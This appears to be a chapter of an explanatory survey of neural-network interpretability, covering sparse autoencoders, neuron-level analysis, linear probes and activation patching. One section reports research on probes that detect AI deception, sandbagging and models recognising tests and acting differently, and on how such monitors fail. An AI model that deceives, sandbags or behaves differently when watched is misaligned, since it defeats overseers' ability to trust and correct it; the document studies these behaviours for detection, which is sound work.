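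Autoencoders also lose information, which researchers can measure by replacing a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicts text. According to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, making this replacement at a single layer with one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. OpenAI reported a roughly tenfold loss in effective training compute for GPT-4, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. Papers had tended to report the rise in prediction loss in a way that made it look small. Bushnaq points out that a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in loss take the most compute.

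An autoencoder that reconstructs activations imperfectly could still be useful. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this by using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. A linear probe on the ordinary activations did this almost perfectly. A probe limited to one autoencoder feature did not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on new prompts of a familiar kind but clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

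The team also trained a probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features. This probe too did worse on unfamiliar prompts, apparently because the autoencoder had discarded some of the information about harmful intent. Autoencoders may still help researchers discover things that nobody has thought to look for, since a probe needs labelled examples of a known property. But the team gave autoencoders a lower priority, and in December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards directly solving problems in AI safety.

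Researchers have kept improving the method. Some variants fix the number of active features instead of penalising the sum of their activations, because the penalty shrinks every activation. Matryoshka autoencoders train a small dictionary inside a larger one and require each to reconstruct the activations alone, which reduces absorption but makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate. Transcoders approximate how an MLP stage transforms its input, rather than reconstructing a set of activations, and researchers use them to build graphs of how features affect one another. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced a method that explains activations in sentences. All of these methods rely on a second trained model to explain the network, so any error in that model becomes an error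 in the explanation.

### The return to neurons

The case for learned features depended on neurons being much worse units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons were wrong to use the MLP's output as the "neurons". The model produces that output by multiplying the neuron activations by a matrix. The result is a vector in the coordinates of the residual stream, so it has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before this multiplication.

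They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked units by their estimated effect on the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, such as "are" and "is". They kept the top units, set all the others to their average activations, and measured how much of the difference remained. Switching from MLP outputs to neuron activations cut the number of units they needed by a factor of about 100. With a better method of estimating each unit's effect, about 200 neurons preserved almost the whole difference, and neurons did about as well as autoencoder features. The result covers only simple sentences built from templates, where 200 units may be enough because so little changes between "The parent" and "The parents". Still, it removes one of the main reasons for preferring learned features.

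Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, had worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and helped to establish the idea of superposition. In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made a much broader claim, that they had misread the evidence. The example they published in 2020 was a car detector whose output went to a set of neurons for dogs. They had taken this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the same form. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the neuron that responded to cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have.

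Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. This is a serious problem for the old explanation, because if a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, a network with the same number of neurons and the same images should have shown just as much of it. In versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

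The mathematics of the toy models is still correct, and the models show that training can produce superposition. But Cammarata disputes whether superposition explains the polysemantic neurons found in real networks.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activation and one for negative. In OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

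Much of the difference depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responded early in training to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts such offshoots as related. That seems fair when someone has watched the neuron develop. Without such a record, a researcher looking for a connection between two groups of texts will often find one, just as the annotators saw patterns along random directions in BERT. The essay calls the 90% a preliminary estimate that changes with the threshold for weak activations, such as a Titanic neuron's weak responses to other voyages and to steam engines.

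### Tests of the new claim

In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every forward pass, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, this would be a rise of 0.058, and the model would typically give the right token a probability about 6% lower. Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss applies to neurons too, but most of the weak activations clearly matter little.

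This makes neurons sparse, though not necessarily interpretable. A network in superposition could also have few strongly active neurons at a time, if few of its features were active. Tigges and colleagues therefore also looked at what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier neurons caused each one and which later neurons it affected, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The others had only a few. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some neurons, however, were polysemantic.

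They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in several ways. Using a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since little random text resembles the passages that activate the neuron. A model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence about what activates a neuron most, but a description could pass this test and still be too broad.

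A third test is harder to pass with a vague description. The researchers removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, then filled in its strong activations with values a simulator had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that perfectly simulated values could have repaired. Unlike the correlation score OpenAI and Transluce used, this measure gives most weight to activations that affect the model's output.

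Shone and Dunlap (2026) reach a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they worked on outside Goodfire, for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They discuss three objections that had led researchers away from neurons, and look mainly at what a neuron adds to the residual stream.

One objection to studying neurons is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron in layer 28 responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to the John who is credited with one of the Gospels, and it adds "John" in both cases. Choi and colleagues' method generated a description of this neuron from texts that activate it, but the description does not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's inputs may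 be as varied as critics said, but if it has the same effect each time, they no longer look arbitrarily packed together.

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. This weakens another objection, that the model's representations change from layer to layer, so a label found at one layer would mean little at the next. They largely agree with the last objection, that a model spreads each fact over many neurons, because they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still read how the model recalled it, but usually couldn't delete it by removing one neuron.

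In their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons selected without any labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, and steered models about as well as trained methods did. They usually detected harm less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features also performed worse than simple probes in DeepMind's test, so neurons do not clearly succeed where learned features failed. Neurons do have the advantage that they are already part of the model and need no further training.

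### Replies, and the number of neurons

Cammarata's essay drew enormous praise online but a cooler response from some specialists. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier, as reported by *Media Monitor*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of the strongest models. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter. The two November papers, which came after these reactions, address Potts's criticism better than Nanda's, because a researcher who can label every neuron may still be unable to say why a model gave a particular answer.

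Older evidence also shows that neurons can be the wrong unit to study. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave fuller and more understandable explanations than neurons. This need not conflict with Cammarata, who thinks early architectures were messier than recent ones. But the best unit may differ between networks, so researchers have to test for it in each one.

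The choice of texts also matters, because researchers most want to explain behaviour in unusual situations, and a neuron that has one role on ordinary web pages might have another in those situations. The BERT results are a good reason to take this possibility seriously. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which documents Goodfire's results came from and wants the same tests run on nonsense, on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

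A further problem is scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it measured the smallest number of neurons per token that kept the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many.

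| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These numbers are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed, because those neurons had to preserve only the preference for one verb form over another, with everything else at its average. The neurons in the table have to preserve the model's full prediction. Explaining one narrow choice can therefore take few neurons, even in a model where fully explaining the prediction of a single token would take hundreds of thousands. The trend suggests that complete explanations get longer as models grow, however easy each neuron is to interpret.

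inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depends on what it includes. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which is active on every token, untouched. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, although a ranking of all the neurons together brings this down to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. They plan a separate labelling study of Cammarata's 90%.

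Both sides may be partly right about superposition, because it could occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream of a model near its full capacity, but not among the model's neurons. The stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If the neurons also computed in superposition, Linsefors argues, interference would add too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Linsefors also cites results from a method that breaks a model's weights into separate components, in which the MLP stages had fewer active components than neurons.

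This argument is about what training is likely to produce, and the evidence for it is still thin. But it fits the results for neurons and would explain why directions remain useful elsewhere. A researcher who wants to know what an MLP stage computes can reasonably start with its neurons, because studying them requires no second model and introduces no reconstruction error. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers still have to look for directions there, either with a sparse autoencoder or, for a property chosen in advance, with a probe.

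## If information can be read out of a layer, does the network use it?

To train a probe that predicts whether the subject of a sentence is plural, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand labelled sentences and saves the activation vector h from one layer for each, leaving the network's own weights alone. A linear probe gives the probability of "plural" as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training finds the vector w and the number b that make the correct labels most likely. If w·h + b is 2, the probability is 0.88. With more than two labels, the probe has one vector per label, stacked into a matrix A, and outputs softmax(Ah + b). The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences, ideally with nouns that were not in the training set, because the probe could have memorised which training nouns are plural.

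A simpler kind of probe takes the average activation on examples with the property and subtracts the average on examples without it. It scores a new activation by projecting it onto the resulting direction. Many studies report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

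Neuroscientists decode brain scans in almost the same way. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe a typical experiment in which people look at stripes at two angles. The experimenter fits a linear boundary to voxel activity in the primary visual cortex on some trials and tests it on the others. If the boundary separates the angles, many researchers take this as strong evidence that the region represents the angle, an inference that Ritchie and colleagues call the decoder's dictum.

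They argue that the dictum is false, because experimenters rarely know what information the classifier uses. For example, classifiers can decode the angle of a striped patch from brain scans, even though cells that prefer the same angle sit together in columns too fine for a typical scan to resolve. The classifier may be using slight unevenness in how voxels sample the columns, a bias related to position in the visual field, or the edges of the patch. Decoding accuracy can also be a misleading way to compare regions. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from area MT, although most MT cells encode direction and fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

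### Present, easy to read, or used

A successful probe could support three different claims: that the information is present in the layer, that it is easy to read out, or that the network uses it.

Showing that a layer contains some information about the input text establishes little, because the text already contains everything the network can work out about it. A layer can lose some of this information but cannot add to it. It can, however, put the information into a more convenient form. A linear probe tests for one such form, in which a single weighted sum is enough to extract the information. A neuron in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum, so a successful probe shows that a later neuron could easily read the information, but not that any neuron does.

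A tiny invented network makes the difference clear. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either +1 or −1, and they agree 90% of the time. It has two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, output = h₁

A probe on h₂ predicts the output correctly 90% of the time. Yet setting h₂ to zero does not change the output on any input, because the output depends only on h₁. The probe succeeds because the inputs are correlated in the data. On new data where the inputs agree half the time, the same probe on the same network is 50% accurate, and where they agree 10% of the time, it is 10% accurate, much worse than guessing. If the inputs always agreed, h₁ and h₂ would be identical in every recording, so no probe could show which one the output depends on.

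### Control tasks

Before asking whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to rule out that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the layer. A powerful enough classifier with enough training data can learn almost any task from activations that identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model, choosing among 45 tags. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same probes to predict those tags. Because the random tags are unrelated to language, a probe can learn them only by memorising words.

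A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was much better at memorising but hardly any better at predicting parts of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6%, while its score on the real tags was still 97.2%. Hewitt and Liang recommended probes that score much higher on the real tags than on the random ones.

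*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control doesn't resemble language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalises complicated probes as well as inaccurate ones. Researchers also compare their results with those from probes on networks with random weights, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends because such probes can also beat chance. These controls help establish what training put into the activations, but not whether the network uses it.

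### Information the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one experiment, they trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. They trained other networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses.

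In one type of network, a probe could tell present from past tense with 82.8% accuracy when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on mixed ones, against 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the network's initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random initial vectors instead, accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, which was still above chance and still about the same whether or not tense could have been useful.

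Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so its presence was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still detect the "c" far more often than chance. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this noise, which suggests that a network with spare capacity may not discard information the task doesn't require. The researchers conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

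### Removing the information

A more direct test is to delete the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the final layer's activations, then removed the directions the classifier used. Removing a single direction w of length 1 means replacing each activation h with h − (w·h)w. They repeated this with a new classifier trained on what remained, until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

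Deleting many directions does damage regardless of what they encode, so the researchers compared each result with the effect of deleting equally many random directions. Before any deletion, BERT identified about 94% of words correctly, a high rate because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Commonest-label guess | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
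|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1% | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information clearly harmed the network's performance, but removing phrase boundaries did not, even though they were easy to read out. Across all six properties tested, including a finer set of parts of speech that the table leaves out, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal.

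The experiment has limits. Removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would damage almost any ability, as the random control confirms. Removing one property can also remove others that correlate with it. When the researchers checked for this by supplying the true labels again and retraining the output layer, word prediction recovered fully for part of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations. The result for phrase boundaries covers only what the last step of the model reads from the final layer, and earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point.

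### What brain decoding can add

Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, checked whether decodable brain signals were related to behaviour, because neuroscientists cannot delete a direction from a person's brain activity. Fifteen people viewed 92 pictures of objects while being scanned. Using the activity around each voxel, the researchers fitted a linear boundary between animate and inanimate objects. If the brain decides with a similar boundary, pictures far from it should be easier to classify, so people should respond to them faster. The researchers therefore compared each picture's distance from the boundary with reaction times from a separate group.

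They could decode whether an object was animate at 11,745 voxels, but distance predicted reaction time at only 6,410 of the voxels they examined, and only for animate objects. The gap was much wider for other categories. Faces and bodies were distinguishable at 10,661 voxels, but distance predicted reaction times to faces at no more than 226 of these and to bodies at none. Humans and other animals were distinguishable at 4,863 voxels, and distance predicted reaction times at none of them.

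This narrows down where the brain might read the information from, but Grootswagers and colleagues say that it does not imply a causal link. In the two-unit network, h₂ also predicts behaviour without affecting it.

### Probes for truth and deception

Recent work on probes has focused on properties that matter for safety. For example, a probe might detect a lie in a model's activations even when the model's text shows no sign of it.

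Early probes for truth often tracked something correlated with it, such as whether a statement contained a negation or how probable its wording was, as Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues recount in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). Probes for deception have a similar problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes on pairs of identical answers, where only the preceding instructions made one honest and the other deceptive. Three reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs, and most of the five also did very well on a new dataset where the instructions again defined the deception. But the best reached only 0.706 on role-play scenarios, where the content of the answer made it deceptive. A probe that Apollo Research trained on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on those scenarios, so larger models may represent deception more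 consistently.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied why such probes fail. They trained a probe on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two datasets about concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on one about sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Probes trained on those datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The information was therefore easy to read in every case, but training on role-play had picked out the wrong direction.

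Restricting the probe to a few well-chosen directions helped a lot, but choosing them well required labelled examples of the new kind of deception. When a language model chose them from descriptions alone, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading dataset but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also reports that probes transfer better when restricted to directions derived from a model playing different characters.

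Al Zami and colleagues tested this persona method on a harder kind of lie, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown that it does. A standard probe in Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. It usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies, much as the probe on h₂ fails when the inputs usually disagree. The persona method did better once the researchers added characters who feign ignorance. But 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

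The researchers therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." In Llama, the persona directions separated these no better than random directions might, so they had mostly been tracking the wording. Another direction, computed by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated the lies from the honest replies in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth.

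### Probes for test awareness

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Developers usually look for this in a model's written reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) built a direction in activation space from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. In each of six models, the direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A prompt's score along the direction was barely related to whether the model mentioned a test on that prompt. Yet in the four models where steering was tried, adding the direction to the activations could make such mentions more frequent or explicit.

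Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Some rewordings of the prompts made the models worse than chance at saying whether they were being tested, but the probes still had an AUROC above 0.98. Such scores could partly reflect prompt format. For example, test questions are multiple-choice more often than real requests are.

The wording used to build the probe matters just as much. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) crossed six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, keeping the tasks identical. Across four sizes of one model family, test awareness appeared to rise strongly with size under some wordings (a correlation of 0.94) and to fall under others (−0.82). Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. This undermines model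 comparisons that rely on a single wording, though it doesn't show that models fail to represent being tested.

None of these studies had a label for whether the model had recognised a prompt as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* by training a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, without discussing the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations. The best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. This probe reached 0.794 on real user conversations but was close to chance on two benchmarks designed to study test awareness. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, did slightly better, with a median of 0.717.

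One direction was almost useless for prediction, with a median of 0.485, but very effective for steering. On a set of harmful requests, the model normally produced the symbol 5% of the time. Adding the direction raised this to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.2%. To see how this might happen, suppose the output of the two-unit network also adds a third unit that is always zero in normal use. Reading that unit predicts nothing, but setting it to 5 changes every output. A successful intervention therefore shows that the network can respond to a direction, but not that the direction explains its ordinary behaviour.

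Donnelly and colleagues' label is imperfect because the symbol mostly follows cues such as the format of exam questions. The probes also came from the original model, and the extra training may have altered its representations. But most real tests of awareness have no label at all, so a probe that fails against this label deserves little trust in those tests.

### When prediction is enough

Some uses of probes do not require the network to use the information. Engineers who build brain–machine interfaces decode neural activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb. Ritchie and colleagues point out that these engineers pay little attention to whether the brain decodes the activity the same way. Similarly, the linear probe that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful prompts would be useful for monitoring a language model even if the model never used the probe's direction. Such a probe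 also takes very little compute, because it needs only one dot product on activations that the model has already produced.

A monitor still depends on its correlation continuing to hold. A probe on h₂ would be a good monitor only while the two inputs agreed, so developers need to test a probe on the kinds of input they expect, including inputs designed to evade it. AUROC alone is not enough, because a monitor has to operate at a threshold that rarely flags honest replies. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies in any model. At those rates, if one reply in a thousand were a lie, only about one flag in 22 would be correct.

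## What do we learn by switching activity off, replacing it or adding to it?

A probe cannot distinguish a unit that affects the output from one that only correlates with it, so researchers also intervene on units. They can remove a unit's activity, replace it with activity from another input, or add to it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, connect this work to the interventionist account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

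### Switching a unit off

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution. In early studies, researchers disabled units at random and found that networks, like brains, tend to get worse gradually rather than fail all at once. Researchers now usually target particular units, and have to decide what to put in place of the activation h:

- Zero ablation sets h to 0.
- Mean ablation sets h to its average over a dataset.
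- Resampling ablation sets h to its value on another input, chosen at random.

The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a unit's activation, h, is 10 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 8 when it is singular. The rest of the network subtracts 9, so the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals h − 9. This difference is 1 after plural subjects, which makes "are" more likely, and −1 after singular ones, which makes "is" more likely.

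Zero ablation changes the difference to −9 on every sentence, which makes "is" about 8,100 times as likely as "are". Most of the unit's activation is a constant that the rest of the network cancels, so a researcher could wrongly conclude from this result that the unit strongly promotes "are". Mean ablation, with equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, sets h to 9 and the difference to 0. It keeps the constant and removes only what varies with the input, so it tests whether the network uses the unit's information.

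However, this unit never has an activation of 9 in normal use, and later neurons might respond to that value in unusual ways. Resampling uses only values the unit takes in normal use. But it gives the network information about the wrong sentence instead of no information, and the researcher has to average over many random draws.

### Copying activity from another run

An ablated unit may have carried several kinds of information, and the researcher cannot tell which of them mattered. Activation patching is more selective, because it compares two prompts that differ in one respect:

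1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The key to the cabinet". The prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one unit's activation with the saved one from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the clean run.

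The usual measure is the difference between two logits, here "are" minus "is". Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs gives a patching score:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run, and 2.0 after the researcher patches one attention head. The score is (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Several heads could each score 0.75, so a head's score is not its share of the total effect.

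Activation patching finds only the parts of a model that deal with what differs between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds parts that deal with the language. Neither patch would find a part that does the same thing for both prompts, even if the model could not answer without it.

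The method also works outside language. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used a network that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran it on the sound of rain and replaced the first MLP stage's activation with the one from a run on the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer. Patching the second or third MLP stage alone also changed the answer. Patching any one of the three stages was therefore enough, but the experiment does not show whether the network needs any particular stage.

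Testing every unit this way is slow because each patch requires another run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass calculates the gradient of the output measure M with respect to each activation h, which is how sensitive M is to small changes in h. Multiplying this gradient by h′ − h gives the estimated effect of replacing h with h′. The estimate is accurate only when M changes approximately linearly between h and h′, so researchers still need to check important results with real patches.

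### Sufficient or necessary

A researcher can also patch in the other direction, by running the clean prompt and inserting the head's activation from the corrupted run. If effects added up, the difference in the invented example would fall from 3.0 to 0. If it falls only to 2.6, the patch has removed 0.4 of the gap of 4.0, or one tenth.

Both results can be correct. A second head might also carry the information that the subject is plural. Restoring the first head in the corrupted run supplies the missing information, while corrupting it in the clean run has little effect because the second head still supplies that information.

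The opposite can happen too. Let a later unit C depend on two earlier units, A and B:

| How C works | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | Behaviour returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

Patching clean activity into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, which patches corrupted activity into a clean run, tests whether the unit is necessary to maintain the behaviour, as does ablation. A unit can be sufficient without being necessary, and vice versa.

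Restoring one component can be sufficient to recover an answer even when the model also relies on others to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved activation already reflects what the head did in the clean run. Restoring the head alone does nothing if the word "Peace" is still corrupted, so a researcher who tested only for sufficiency would miss the head.

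### Following one path

Patching a unit can affect everything later in the network. To find out which of those later parts matter, researchers can use path patching, which changes what one part receives from the unit while the others receive the original activation. Wang and colleagues introduced an early version in 2022, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths from input to output.

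Suppose a network's stream starts at 1. Stage A adds twice the value it receives, raising the stream to 3. Stage B then adds three times the value it receives, raising the stream to 12. On a comparison input of 0, stage A would add 0.

Replacing A's output with 0 everywhere lowers the result from 12 to 4, because B now receives 1 and adds only 3. Replacing A's output only where B reads it gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and replacing it only in the final sum gives 1 + 0 + 9 = 10. A's total effect of 8 is therefore 6 through B plus 2 directly. The parts add up here because both stages are linear, but in a real network they may not.

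Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test an explanation of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has seen before. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head helps the model predict "athan". In the simplest explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the token that came before it. The induction head then finds a token marked with "N" and copies it.

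In a model with two attention layers, the researchers kept the paths that this simple explanation requires and fed unrelated text into the other paths through two induction heads. They scored the result on a scale where 100% means matching the model's loss on every example and 0% means doing no better than assuming the two heads do not matter. The explanation scored 28.2%. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, which pass on information about the token at their own position, raised the score to 48.6%. The simple explanation described a real part of the mechanism but left out much of the information the induction heads used.

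### Direct and indirect effects

These experiments are a form of causal mediation analysis, an older framework. For example, a drug might treat an illness directly but also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches might affect the illness too. The drug's total effect is the whole change in the illness when patients take it. The indirect effect passes through the aspirin, and the direct effect does not.

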